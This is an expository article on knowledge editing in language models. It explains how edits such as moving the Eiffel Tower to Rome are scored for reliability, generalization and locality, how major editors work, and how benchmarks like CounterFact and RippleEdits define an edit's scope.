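# Edit scope in fact editing, and the tradeoff between generalization and locality

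## What a fact edit is and what it is supposed to change

Fact editing changes one piece of knowledge in a trained language model without retraining it. Most papers call it knowledge editing or model editing. Language models learn facts from a large body of text that contains mistakes and stops at some date. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, give the example of a model trained in 2019, which might still rank Theresa May above Boris Johnson as prime minister of the United Kingdom. Retraining on newer text could correct the answer, but *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) calls this "prohibitively expensive". Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training on a small amount of new data, takes less computation. But according to *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), it changes the model's parameters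 without constraint and can destroy unrelated knowledge.

Some researchers instead edit facts to find out where a model stores them. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced which internal computations matter when a model recalls a fact, then altered the weights behind those computations to see whether the recalled fact changed.

### The edit request and the Eiffel Tower

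An editor is a procedure that takes a model and an edit request and returns a changed model. The edit request consists of an input and its new answer, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "Rome". The underlying fact is a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, here (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). The edit replaces the object o with a new object o*, which Wang and colleagues write as (s, r, o → o*). Many sentences and questions can express the same triple, but the editor usually receives only one of them.

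In the field's best-known edit, Meng and colleagues moved the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome in the model GPT-J. The new fact is deliberately false. A model might already have partly learned a true update, but it gives a counterfactual a low probability beforehand, so success afterwards can be attributed more clearly to the edit.

Six inputs are enough to show what the edit should and should not do:

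| Input | Kind of test | Answer before | Correct answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in" | the edited input itself | Paris | Rome |
| "Where does the Eiffel Tower stand?" | paraphrase | Paris | Rome |
| "Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?" | consequence | France | Italy |
| "Which city is the Louvre in?" | neighbouring subject | Paris | Paris |
| "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?" | another fact about the same subject | 330 metres | 330 metres |
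| "What sports team does Messi play for?" | unrelated fact | the model's old answer | the same answer |

The first three inputs in the table are in scope because their correct answers change. The other three are out of scope, and their answers should not change. The edit scope is the set of all in-scope inputs. These cases are clear enough to start from, but the exact boundary of the scope is harder to determine than the table suggests.

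The country question has its own row because an editor can handle paraphrases well and still miss the changes that follow from the new fact, which researchers call ripple effects. Jacques Thibodeau (2022), in *But is it really in Rome?*, tested the Eiffel Tower edit, mostly on GPT-2, and found that the model placed the tower in Rome only when the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower". When a prompt was about Rome but didn't name the tower, the model mentioned the Colosseum, and when a prompt was about Paris, the model still placed the tower there.

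The Louvre and the tower's height also need separate rows, since an edit can damage one and leave the other alone. The Louvre question shares the edited relation and the old answer, while the height question shares the subject. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of damage in Llama-3.1-8B with MEMIT, an editor that writes new facts directly into a model's weights. On questions about a different relation of the edited subject, the new object beat the correct answer in about 73% of cases, compared with 2% before editing. On questions about the same relation of a different subject, the rate rose only from 10% to 18%. A test with only questions like the Louvre one would have missed most of the damage.

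### Reliability, generalization and locality

Researchers score an edit on three properties. Reliability, which some papers call efficacy, is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the edited input. Generalization is how often it gives the right new answer to other in-scope inputs. Locality, or specificity, is how much of its behaviour on out-of-scope inputs stays the same. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still lists these as the properties researchers have traditionally evaluated.

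All three are simple averages. Let f be the original model and f′ the edited one, and let x_e be the edited input. Let I be a set of other in-scope test inputs and O a set of out-of-scope ones. Write y*(x) for the correct answer to x after the edit, and let **1**[…] equal 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it fails. For a single edit:

$$\text{reliability} = \mathbf{1}[f'(x_e) = o^*]$$

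$$\text{generalization} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{x \in I} \mathbf{1}[f'(x) = y^*(x)]$$

$$\text{locality} = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{x \in O} \mathbf{1}[f'(x) = f(x)]$$

A benchmark then averages each score over all its edits. Suppose an edited model gives "Rome" for the edited input and the paraphrase but "France" for the country. Its reliability is 1 and its generalization is 1/2. If it also gives "Rome" as the Louvre's location but keeps its old answers on the tower's height and on Messi, its locality is 2/3.

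Two details of these formulas matter for reading published scores. Locality compares the edited model with the original model, not with the facts, so if the original model says Messi plays for Barcelona, a perfectly local edit to another fact preserves that answer even if it is out of date. Generalization depends on which inputs a benchmark includes in I. In *Editing Large Language Models*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) define the in-scope set as the edited input plus its equivalence neighbourhood, meaning the inputs that ask the same thing, and expect the same new answer to all of them. This works for paraphrases but not for the country question, whose right answer is "Italy", so they score consequences separately as portability. In most papers, a high generalization score therefore means that the edit carried over to rewordings, and it gives little information about ripple effects.

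Mitchell and colleagues used a finer measure of locality, the KL divergence between the original and edited models' outputs on unrelated inputs. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so it detects shifts in the probabilities even when the top answer stays the same.

Mitchell and colleagues merged reliability and generalization into a single "edit success" figure, but it is useful to keep reliability, generalization and locality separate because an editor that nobody would want can easily satisfy any one of them. For example, a lookup table could return "Rome" if the input is exactly "The Eiffel Tower is in" and pass every other input to the original model. Its reliability and locality would be perfect, but its generalization would be zero, because "Where does the Eiffel Tower stand?" would still yield Paris. A model that outputs "Rome" for every input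 is correct on the edited input and every paraphrase, so it gets a perfect generalization score on a benchmark that tests only rewordings. Its locality is close to zero, since the only out-of-scope answers it leaves unchanged are those that were already Rome. An editor that does nothing has perfect locality. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) reports this baseline for Llama3-8B-Instruct on CounterFact, a benchmark of false facts, with 100% locality and about 1% on each of the other two scores.

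Real editing methods have come close to these caricatures. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on one counterfactual at a time and counted a paraphrase as a success when the new answer became more probable than the old one. Plain fine-tuning succeeded on 96.6% of paraphrases, but on neighbouring subjects the correct answer remained more probable than the new one only 10.3% of the time, compared with 83% in the unedited model. Limiting how far any weight could move raised the score on neighbouring subjects to 78.6% but lowered the paraphrase score to 47.9%. Both versions scored above 99% on the edited input itself, so a test of reliability alone would not have shown the difference between them.

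### What there is to edit inside a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state, and each layer updates it by addition:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

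Here h is the hidden state of token i at layer l. The term a comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term m comes from the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each token separately. The model uses the last token's hidden state in the final layer to compute a probability for every next token. Before the edit, the most probable next token after "The Eiffel Tower is in" is "Paris".

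The MLP layers matter most for fact editing. Meng and colleagues treat an MLP as a store of associations, in which a key vector that represents the subject selects a value vector that carries properties of that subject. Their tracing experiments suggested that recall happens in the MLPs of the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

Editors fall into a few families, according to what they do with this machinery.

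Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the edit request, raising the probability of o* until the model produces it. With a single example it tends to overfit, which Mitchell and colleagues blame for failures of both generalization and locality. A recent variant in *Believe It or Not* (2025) trains on varied synthetic documents that all treat the new fact as true. Without precautions, the resulting model mentions the implanted fact in reply to unrelated queries.

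Learned editors use a second, smaller network trained to predict the weight change. MEND, the editor of Mitchell and colleagues, transforms the change that fine-tuning would make into a more targeted one. Each of its training examples pairs an edit with a paraphrase and an unrelated input. The training loss adds a penalty for getting the paraphrase wrong to a penalty for changing the model's output on the unrelated input. A coefficient on the first penalty, chosen in advance, sets the tradeoff between generalization and locality.

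Locate-then-edit methods pick a layer and write a new key-value pair into its weights. ROME, from Meng and colleagues, changes one MLP layer. MEMIT spreads many edits over several layers, and AlphaEdit is a later refinement.

External-memory methods leave the original weights unchanged. SERAC, which Yao and colleagues describe, stores the edits in a list, and a classifier estimates whether a new input falls within the scope of any of them. If it does, a separate model answers using the stored edit; otherwise the original model answers. Other methods in this family put the new fact into the prompt.

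### Built in, or made by methods and metrics?

An edit request specifies one input and one answer, and Ye and colleagues point out that this leaves the model's other answers undetermined. Infinitely many models could fit the request perfectly and differ on every other question, including the tower's country and the Louvre's city. Those answers must depend on something other than the request, such as the original model, the editor's design or the learning rate. This explains why editors can differ so much, but not why better generalization so often comes with worse locality.

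One explanation for the tradeoff between generalization and locality is the way models store facts. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) states a theorem, the "Locality-Generalisation Impossibility", that attributes the conflict to how facts are packed together in a model's weights. The theorem would apply to future editors as well as to ROME. For Llama-2 7B, the paper gives an editing budget of about 13 and recommends fine-tuning again beyond that. The theorem depends on an assumption about the geometry of stored facts, and models that violate it may partly avoid the conflict.

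Others attribute more of the failure to how edits are implemented and tested. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) attributes the poor record of fine-tuning to a flawed implementation. Ye and colleagues think that much of the reported failure to generalize comes from the test format, in which a model completes a bare sentence fragment. They edited Qwen3.5-9B with ROME and asked it questions in an ordinary chat that required an extra step of reasoning. Its answers scored 65.8 out of 100 for agreement with the new fact, compared with 6.4 for the unedited model. This is good evidence that edits reach further than the older tests indicated. It is weaker evidence about side effects, because the same editor and model still favoured the new object 67% of the time on questions about other relations of the edited subject.

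The results of Jeong and colleagues don't fully fit either explanation. They made 3,000 edits by fine-tuning, with a training objective that stops raising the new answer's probability once it is high enough and keeps the other probabilities near their old values. On CounterFact with Llama3-8B-Instruct, locality rose from 1.9% under a strong earlier fine-tuning method to 44.8%, but generalization fell from 55.8% to 47.4%. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, locality rose from 8.1% to 29.5% and generalization from 55.2% to 68.1%, so at least some of the earlier loss on Qwen was avoidable. Locality remained far below 100% in both models. These results don't settle how much of the tradeoff between generalization and locality is inherent in editing and how much comes from particular methods and metrics.

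## Which inputs an edit ought to govern

To find the scope of an edit, such as one that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, researchers must decide which answers are correct after it. Early definitions of scope included only rewordings of the edited question. Later ones added the consequences of the new fact, and the widest includes any claim that the new fact makes more or less likely. The same editing method can therefore seem precise or faulty depending on the definition.

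### Paraphrases only

De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, gave an early formal definition. In their example a model answers "Namibia" when someone asks for the capital of Namibia, and the edit changes the answer to "Windhoek". For each edited input x they define two sets. P^x contains x and other inputs with the same meaning, such as machine-generated paraphrases. O^x contains other inputs, together with the model's old predictions for them. They then train an editor to solve

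$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{\hat{x} \in P^x} L(\theta'; \hat{x}, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\theta, \theta', f; O^x) \le m$$

Here a is the new answer, θ and θ′ are the model's weights before and after the edit, and φ is the editor's parameters. The loss L is high when the edited model assigns a low probability to a. C measures how much the edit changes the model's outputs on O^x, and m is the largest change allowed. Every input therefore either takes the new answer or keeps its old prediction. De Cao and colleagues want the old predictions kept because users may have analysed and tested them before deploying the model.

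This definition excludes the consequences of an edit. Under it, the answer to the question about the tower's country should not change, so an editor would score lower for changing "France" to "Italy". Elsewhere, De Cao and colleagues describe the goal more broadly and allow a prediction to change if a revised fact influences it, which would include the country question. They probably left consequences out of the formal definition for practical reasons. A machine can easily generate paraphrases, which all share one answer, while each consequence needs its own answer.

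In their 2021 paper on MEND, Mitchell and colleagues also expected an edit to carry over only to its equivalence neighbourhood. They tested locality on randomly drawn inputs, such as the question about Messi's team. Random inputs are almost always far from the edit, so this test rarely includes questions like the one about the Louvre.

The survey by Wang and colleagues defines in-scope inputs as every wording of the edited subject and relation, and requires the edited model to keep its old output on all other inputs. It also requires portability, so an edit that changes the president of the United States should update the president's party too. But the party question isn't a wording of the edited question, so a model can't update the party without violating the requirement to keep its old output on all other inputs.

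Definitions of this kind are still in use. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) describes an edit's scope as a neighbourhood of semantically connected inputs, and out-of-scope inputs as those unrelated to the edit. The Louvre question fits neither description well, because it is clearly connected to the Eiffel Tower's location but its answer should stay the same.

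### Every input whose true answer changes

A year after MEND, the same group proposed a wider definition. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines the scope S(z) of an edit request z as the set of inputs whose true label the edit affects. The scope of several edits is the union of their scopes. For the edit that makes Boris Johnson prime minister, S(z) includes rewordings, but also "Boris Johnson is the PM of where?" and "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM". The correct answers are "the UK" and "false", so an editor can't succeed by repeating "Boris Johnson" whenever the topic comes up.

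The definition doesn't give anyone a way to list the members of S(z). Mitchell and colleagues concede that the correct scope "may be unknown or ambiguous", and they specify it by examples instead. They use two sampling functions:

- I(z) returns an in-scope input together with its correct new answer. The examples come from hand annotation or from automatic methods such as back-translation, which produces a paraphrase by translating a sentence into another language and back.
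- O(z) returns an out-of-scope input. It needs no correct answer, because the edited model only has to repeat what the original model said. Some examples come from hand annotation, and others are the sentences closest in meaning to the edit according to a separate language model.

Their two scores are averages over these samples. Edit success is the share of in-scope inputs that the edited model answers correctly. Drawdown is the share of out-of-scope answers that changed, so it equals one minus locality. In practice, the scope of an edit is now whatever I and O sample. The same functions supply the training data for the group's editor, SERAC, which learns to recognise in-scope inputs.

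A sampling function can make the test easy or difficult. Mitchell and colleagues call an in-scope input hard if the model must reason from the edit to reach the answer, and an out-of-scope input hard if it closely resembles the edit in meaning. One of their edits changes the classification of a ship, the USS Lawrence, to "Gearing-class destroyer". A hard in-scope input is the question of whether the Lawrence was a Paulding-class destroyer, to which the answer is now "false". A hard out-of-scope input is a question about the class of a different ship, the USS Sumner, in almost exactly the words of the edit request. The out-of-scope question looks more like the edit than the in-scope one, so an editor that determines scope by surface resemblance will get both wrong.

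For an edit about the Eiffel Tower, "True or false: the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is a hard in-scope input, and the Louvre question is a hard out-of-scope one. In one of the group's subtler cases, the edit concerns which American football teams reached the Super Bowl between 1995 and 2018, and the out-of-scope claim is nearly the same statement about 1995 to 2017.

Sampling functions also involve choices that S(z) alone would not determine. In a test of editing a chatbot's opinions, each request names a topic and a sentiment, such as a positive view of vaccines. Mitchell and colleagues collected 15,989 topics and treated prompts about every topic other than the edited one as out of scope. Under that rule, if an edit also made the chatbot more positive about a closely related topic, that change would count as damage, although many people would call it a consequence of the edit.

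The scope of an edit is easier to defend when the edit reflects a real change, such as a new prime minister, because the correct answers to related questions can be checked against the facts. For a false edit, such as one that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, someone has to work out what else would be true if it were there.

### What follows from the edit and the facts kept

In *EVEDIT*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) approach this with formal logic. They treat a model's knowledge as a set K of propositions that the model holds true, and write B(K) for everything that can be deduced from K. They assume that K already contains all its consequences, which is only roughly true of a real language model. The edit is another set of propositions, E.

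Their first new concept is the deduction anchor, a subset of the old knowledge that stays true throughout the edit. With A for the anchor, the editing boundary is everything that follows from the anchor and the edit together:

$$\text{editing boundary} = B(A \cup E)$$

An edit then proceeds in two steps. The first finds the set D of old propositions that the boundary contradicts. The second deletes D, adds the edit, and draws all the consequences, which gives the new knowledge K′:

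$$D = \{\, p \in K : \neg p \in B(A \cup E) \,\}$$

$$K' = B\big((K \setminus D) \cup E\big)$$

The result is consistent only if nothing that follows from the remaining old knowledge contradicts the boundary. In symbols, ¬k ("not k") must lie outside B(A ∪ E) for every k in B(K \ D). Otherwise, K′ can contain both a proposition and its negation. In classical logic a contradiction implies every proposition, so every proposition would count as true in the edited system, which Liu and colleagues call knowledge explosion.

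Suppose the model holds two old facts:

- p: the Eiffel Tower is in France.
- q: Rome is in Italy.

Suppose the rules of deduction include that a building is in the same country as its city, and that nothing is in two countries. The edit "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" contradicts neither p nor q alone, because the tower could be in France if Rome were too. But it implies that p and q can't both be true. Liu and colleagues call an edit with this property non-local, and their theorems concern non-local edits that also contradict something the model already holds.

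With an empty anchor, the boundary contains only what follows from the edit. It contains neither "not p" nor "not q", so D includes neither fact and both remain in the model. The edited model then contains a contradiction: the tower is in Rome, Rome is in Italy, and the tower is in France. Liu and colleagues prove that an empty anchor leads to a contradiction for every edit of this kind.

At the other extreme, a maximal anchor would keep every old fact that doesn't contradict the edit on its own. That anchor contains both p and q, so it is inconsistent with the edit before any deletion. Liu and colleagues treat this as another route to knowledge explosion, but their formulas, read literally, give a different bad result. An inconsistent boundary contains the negation of every proposition, so D contains all the old knowledge, and the edited model retains only the edit and its consequences.

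A workable anchor has to keep some of the old facts that compete with each other and give up the rest. Three choices for the tower are:

| Old facts in the anchor | What the edit then means | Country of the tower | Country of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome is in Italy; Paris is in France | the tower moved | Italy | France |
| The tower is in France; Paris is in France | Rome is in France | France | France |
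| Rome is in Italy; the tower and Paris are in the same country | Paris is in Italy | Italy | Italy |

All three rows are consistent with the edit request. Under the first, the question about the tower's country is in scope and the question about the Louvre's country is not. Under the second, the tower's country stays the same, but the answer to every question about Rome's country changes. Under the third, the Louvre is in Italy along with the rest of Paris. A test that counts "Italy" as correct for the tower and "France" as correct for the Louvre is based on the first row, though this is usually left unstated.

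Liu and colleagues prove that a consistent anchor always exists for such edits. The proof goes through a list of the old facts and keeps each one that is consistent with the edit and the facts already kept. The result depends on the order of the list. If "Rome is in Italy" comes before "The Eiffel Tower is in France", the tower ends up in Italy, and if the order is reversed, Rome ends up in France. Logical consistency alone therefore doesn't determine which way of making the edit to prefer.

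Liu and colleagues attribute the empty anchor to the scope definition in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, which they read as covering only paraphrases. But that definition explicitly includes entailed facts, so their criticism applies better to definitions that are limited to paraphrases. They attribute the maximal anchor to *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), which widened testing to the consequences of an edit.

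### Uncertainty after an edit, and events as a remedy

Language models don't deduce everything from a contradiction, so Liu and colleagues needed a version of the theory they could test. They count a proposition as known if the model gives its answer a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is below one half. Two incompatible answers to the same question can't both pass that threshold. They therefore expected a contradiction to make the model less certain, which might push both answers below the threshold and leave fewer propositions known than before.

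One test gave a model a sentence of the form "A is located near to B", where A and B were cities in different countries, and then asked which country A was in. The test varied B and compared the probability of the model's top answer with and without the sentence. That probability fell after the false sentences, and it seemed to fall further in models that reason better.

Liu and colleagues put the sentences in the prompt without changing the model's weights, so the experiment shows how models reason from a false premise and doesn't directly measure what an editor like ROME does to stored facts. Lower certainty may also be the right response. A person who learned from a reliable source that Paris is near Rome would have good reason to doubt what they knew about geography. The result is better evidence that a fact stated alone doesn't settle related questions than that editing damages knowledge.

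Their remedy is to edit with a description of an event, which usually makes clear which old facts still hold. For example, "In 2027, engineers took the Eiffel Tower apart and rebuilt it in Rome" implies that Rome is still in Italy, that Paris is still in France, and that the tower stood in Paris until then. *Event-level Knowledge Editing* (2024) makes a similar proposal on the grounds that real updates come from events and that one event can change several triples at once.

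Liu and colleagues built their benchmark from the 21,918 false facts in CounterFact. They used GPT-3.5 to remove those that could not happen as future events and to write an event for each of the remaining 15,157. One event describes how the violinist Toko Yasuda discovered a passion for the piano in 2024 and began to prepare a concert. They tested 500 events with five questions each. The event doesn't answer one of the five, such as how many hours a day Yasuda practises, and the correct answer to that one is "I don't know".

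LLaMA2-7B-Chat answered related questions with more certainty when the prompt described the event than when it gave only the bare fact. This is partly to be expected, since an event description contains more information and the questions came from those descriptions. But the advantage remained when Liu and colleagues generated the questions from the bare facts, which should have favoured the facts.

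Getting the events into the weights was much harder. ROME and MEMIT accept only triples, so Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 split each event into several. They scored the answers' agreement with the event from 0 to 1. For single edits and answerable questions, the unedited model scored 0.347, ROME 0.344 and MEMIT 0.342, so neither editor improved the score. Placing the event in the prompt raised the score to 0.739.

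The paper's own method, Self-Edit, has the original model write questions about the event and answer them with the event in its context. It then fine-tunes the model to recite the event before answering. Self-Edit scored 0.523 and kept that score with 59 events at once, the most that fit into the prompt, while the prompting method fell to 0.495.

After Self-Edit, the model was poor at recognising the limits of an event. It answered "I don't know" to only 32% of the unanswerable questions, and about 70% of its "I don't know" answers were to questions that did have an answer. An event can make the intended scope clearer, but an editing method may still fail to keep to it. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a vague description leaves some ambiguity.

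### Is scope a fact or a choice?

When the United Kingdom gets a new prime minister, the prime minister's party, age and home constituency are public facts, so anyone can look them up to check whether an edited model updated the right answers. The scope of a true update like this one is a matter of fact, and a test can define it incorrectly.

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) ask how far this extends. They point out that model editing is a form of belief revision, the question of how a rational agent should change its other beliefs when it learns something new. Philosophers have worked on this question for decades without agreeing on a theory. One of the paper's examples is the news that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, so it is unclear what an edited model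 should say about Obama's nationality.

The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1979 that the best candidate is the possible world most similar to ours. This gives a plausible result for the Eiffel Tower, since moving one building seems a smaller change than moving a capital city into another country. But similarity doesn't always identify a single world. Hase and colleagues argue that if the prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, there would be many possible new addresses and little reason to prefer one. They find more extreme edits, such as a moon made of cheese, even harder because nobody can list the consequences.

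They take Bayesian reasoning as the standard, in which beliefs come in degrees and new evidence changes each one by a definite amount. On this view a claim c is strictly out of scope for an edit e only if learning e leaves its probability unchanged:

$$P(c \mid e) = P(c)$$

Scope then becomes a matter of degree. If a model learns that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, it should change its estimate of whether the species is venomous, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much. A benchmark that requires one correct answer per question can't easily include such a case.

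To determine exactly how an edit should change related facts, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world from entities and relations in the database Wikidata. They made some facts depend on others, so that a person who attended a school of architecture is likely to be an architect. They trained a language model from scratch on sentences about this world and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. After an edit, the Bayesian model gives the correct probability for every related fact. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from the correct ones.

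In such a world, the correct scope of an edit is a matter of fact, but it depends on what the agent believed beforehand. Two rational agents with different background beliefs can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work that checked a language model's background beliefs before judging its response to an edit, so some apparent failures may have been reasonable conclusions from unusual beliefs.

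There is also a good case that an edit's scope is a choice. Hase and colleagues note that a language model may be more like a database than an agent with beliefs. The people who maintain a database decide which entries an update should change and are responsible for any inconsistency. Their choice can depend on the purpose of the edit. A novelist might want to move the tower to Rome with no further consequences, while a researcher who studies how models reason might want as many consequences as possible.

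*When Successful Knowledge Graph Edits Displace Correct Answers* (2026) recommends choosing a protected scope that fits the application before evaluating an editor. It studies knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples, and models that rank possible answers to a query. If an application returns several answers to one query, the other correct answers need to keep their ranks after an edit. If the edited entity can also compete in other queries with the same relation, the correct answers to those queries need protection too. KGEditor got the target answer into the top ten in 99.16% of 3,086 cases, but 12.38% of its edits displaced at least one correct answer within this wider scope. An evaluation with a narrower scope could have missed some of that damage.

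Similar decisions arise when inputs include pictures. *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing* (2026) counts other forms of the same evidence as in scope, so a photograph of the Eiffel Tower with the question "Which city is this in?" should now yield "Rome". Among edits that succeeded on the original request, 28.6% failed on such variants and 7.2% changed answers outside the scope. Someone who defined scope by written paraphrases alone would not count the 28.6% as failures.

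The two views conflict less than they appear to, because the choice between them mostly concerns the deduction anchor. Once someone has decided that Rome stays in Italy, moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome also moves it to Italy, and an editor that leaves it in France has made a mistake. The choice hardly affects paraphrases and direct contradictions, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", but it heavily affects remote and merely probable consequences. For those consequences, a low generalization score may show only that the editor and the test were designed for different scopes.

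### Why an edit request doesn't settle the other answers

Even if everyone agrees that the edit should move the tower to Italy and leave the Louvre in Paris, the edit request doesn't determine these answers. Ye and colleagues call this problem non-identifiability because the data don't identify a unique model.

A language model's behaviour consists of a separate probability distribution for the next token after every possible opening, or prefix. The edit request supplies one text, "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", which we can write as tokens w₁ to wₙ. A target distribution p gives this text a probability of 1 and every other text a probability of 0. The distance between p and the edited model is their KL divergence, which in this case reduces to

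$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, P_{\theta'}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_{\theta'}(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})$$

The fit is perfect when the sum is zero. Each term depends only on the model's prediction after some opening part of that one sentence. The question "Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?" is not an opening part of that sentence, so the sum does not depend on the model's answer to it.

Three models could all complete the edited sentence with "Rome" but answer the country question differently, with "Italy", "France" and "Rome". All three fit the request equally well, so a procedure that looks only at that fit can't tell them apart. It also can't distinguish models that differ only in their answers to the Louvre question or any other input outside the edited sentence. Ye and colleagues add that many different settings of the weights can produce exactly the same behaviour, so the request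 doesn't determine the weights either.

An editor's inductive bias, or built-in preference, is whatever makes it arrive at one of these models and not another. This bias includes the original weights, since an editor starts from them and usually stays close, and the decision to change only one layer. MEMIT trains the model to replace the internal vector for "Eiffel Tower" with a new one that leads to "Rome" when the prompt asks for the tower's city. That training fits both the rule "the Eiffel Tower's city is Rome" and the cruder rule "say Rome whenever the Eiffel Tower comes up". Ye and colleagues measured a high error rate on other questions about the edited subject, which suggests that MEMIT often produces something closer to the cruder rule.

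A preference can also arise by accident. ROME and MEMIT find the new vector with a high learning rate of 0.5, and later editing methods, including AlphaEdit, use the same setting. Ye and colleagues found that this rate produces vectors far larger than any the model normally uses. A built-in limit then shrinks them, but they remain outside the normal range.

Lowering the rate to 0.01 brought the vectors back into that range. With this change alone, MEMIT did better on every measure in the comparison than MEMIT-LTI, a version with three sets of constraints designed to prevent overfitting. Both learning rates fit the edit request equally well, so it was impossible to tell from that fit which rate was better.

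Ye and colleagues describe three ways to supply the missing information:

- Add more inputs to the request, for example by training on the country question as well. This works for the inputs added, but it costs data and computation, which editing was meant to save.
- Build a better preference by hand, as locate-then-edit methods try to do from studies of where models store facts.
- Learn the preference from examples, as MEND does. This requires good examples of what edited models should do.

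They place more hope in the model's own reasoning, because a model that has learned that the tower is now in Rome and still knows that Rome is in Italy can combine the two facts when a user asks which country the tower is in.

The argument proves that success on the edited input guarantees neither generalization nor locality, but not that the two conflict. If a model's answers to different prompts can vary independently, then some model that fits the request perfectly also answers "Italy" for the tower's country and "Paris" for the Louvre's city. In a real transformer, the answers can't vary independently because the same weights help produce many of them. To prove that the tradeoff is unavoidable, one would have to take these shared weights into account and show that no change to them gets both answers right.

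## How benchmarks turn scope into test questions

An edit request doesn't specify most of the answers an edited model should give, so benchmark builders have to decide them. For the edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, they choose some questions whose answers should change and others whose answers should stay the same. A generalization or locality score means little to a reader who doesn't know how they chose the questions.

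### Rewordings in zsRE and CounterFact

The oldest of the widely used tests, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), began in 2017 as a set of questions about facts. De Cao and colleagues were the first to use it for editing. In one record printed by Meng and colleagues, the edit request is "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" with the answer 1958. One rewording that tests generalization is "What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58?"

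In the version that most editing papers use, the rewordings come from back-translation, although *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* calls them human-generated. The Panzer question reads like machine output, and launching a tank isn't quite the same as commissioning it. A model that gets the question wrong may have failed to generalize, or may have taken the clumsy wording literally.

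Meng and colleagues built CounterFact from ParaRel, a collection of facts with several human-written sentence templates for each relation, such as "{} plays the sport of". For each edit, they took a true fact and replaced its object with a false one that another subject has for the same relation, such as one city for another. They used one template for the edit request and two others as paraphrase prompts.

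Both benchmarks require the same new answer to every rewording, which is the narrowest definition of scope. The rewordings also repeat the subject's name, so a model that outputs "Rome" whenever the Eiffel Tower is mentioned would pass all of them.

### Consequences in RippleEdits

A model can also answer every reworded question correctly and still place the tower in France. Roi Cohen, Eden Biran and colleagues built the benchmark RippleEdits to test for this. It consists of 2,000 facts recently added to the database Wikidata, 1,000 false changes to randomly chosen facts and 1,000 false changes to facts about popular subjects.

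The test questions cover only facts within two steps of the edited subject or object. For each of 54 relations, Cohen and colleagues listed the other relations that depend on it and wrote a rule for working out each new answer. The list for "mother" includes siblings, aunts and uncles, because a person with a different mother would have different relatives. A program then applies these rules to Wikidata and turns the results into questions.

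RippleEdits has six kinds of question. The paper illustrates them with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The last column applies the same criteria to the Eiffel Tower.

| Criterion | Correct after the Prince edit | Correct after the Eiffel Tower edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's sibling is Prince | The tower is in Italy |
| Compositionality I: combine the edit with a fact about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | The mayor of the tower's city is the mayor of Rome |
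| Compositionality II: reach the edited subject through another subject | Carminowe is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records | The best-known work of Gustave Eiffel's company is in Rome |
| Subject aliasing | Carminowe is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson | "La tour Eiffel" is in Rome |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | No equivalent, since the tower is in only one city |
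| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same | The tower is still 330 metres tall |

The first four criteria test whether the answers that should change do change, and the last two test whether other answers stay the same. This notion of scope is much wider than that of the paraphrase tests, but it still covers only consequences that someone could express as a rule.

In 2023, Cohen and colleagues tested the editing methods MEND, ROME and MEMIT on models with up to 20 billion parameters. The methods did poorly, with average accuracy ranging from 38% to 66%. The edited models handled aliases well, with at least 86.8% correct in every setting, but did much worse on logical consequences, especially for well-known subjects. After ROME edits, GPT-J got 53.8% of the logical consequences right in the random subset and 5.5% in the popular one. Popular subjects have more facts that depend on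 the edited one, which may explain the difference.

In-context editing, which doesn't change the model's weights, scored best. It puts the new fact in the prompt before the test question, in a form like "Imagine that Rome would have been the city of the Eiffel Tower". Averaged over the three subsets, it beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

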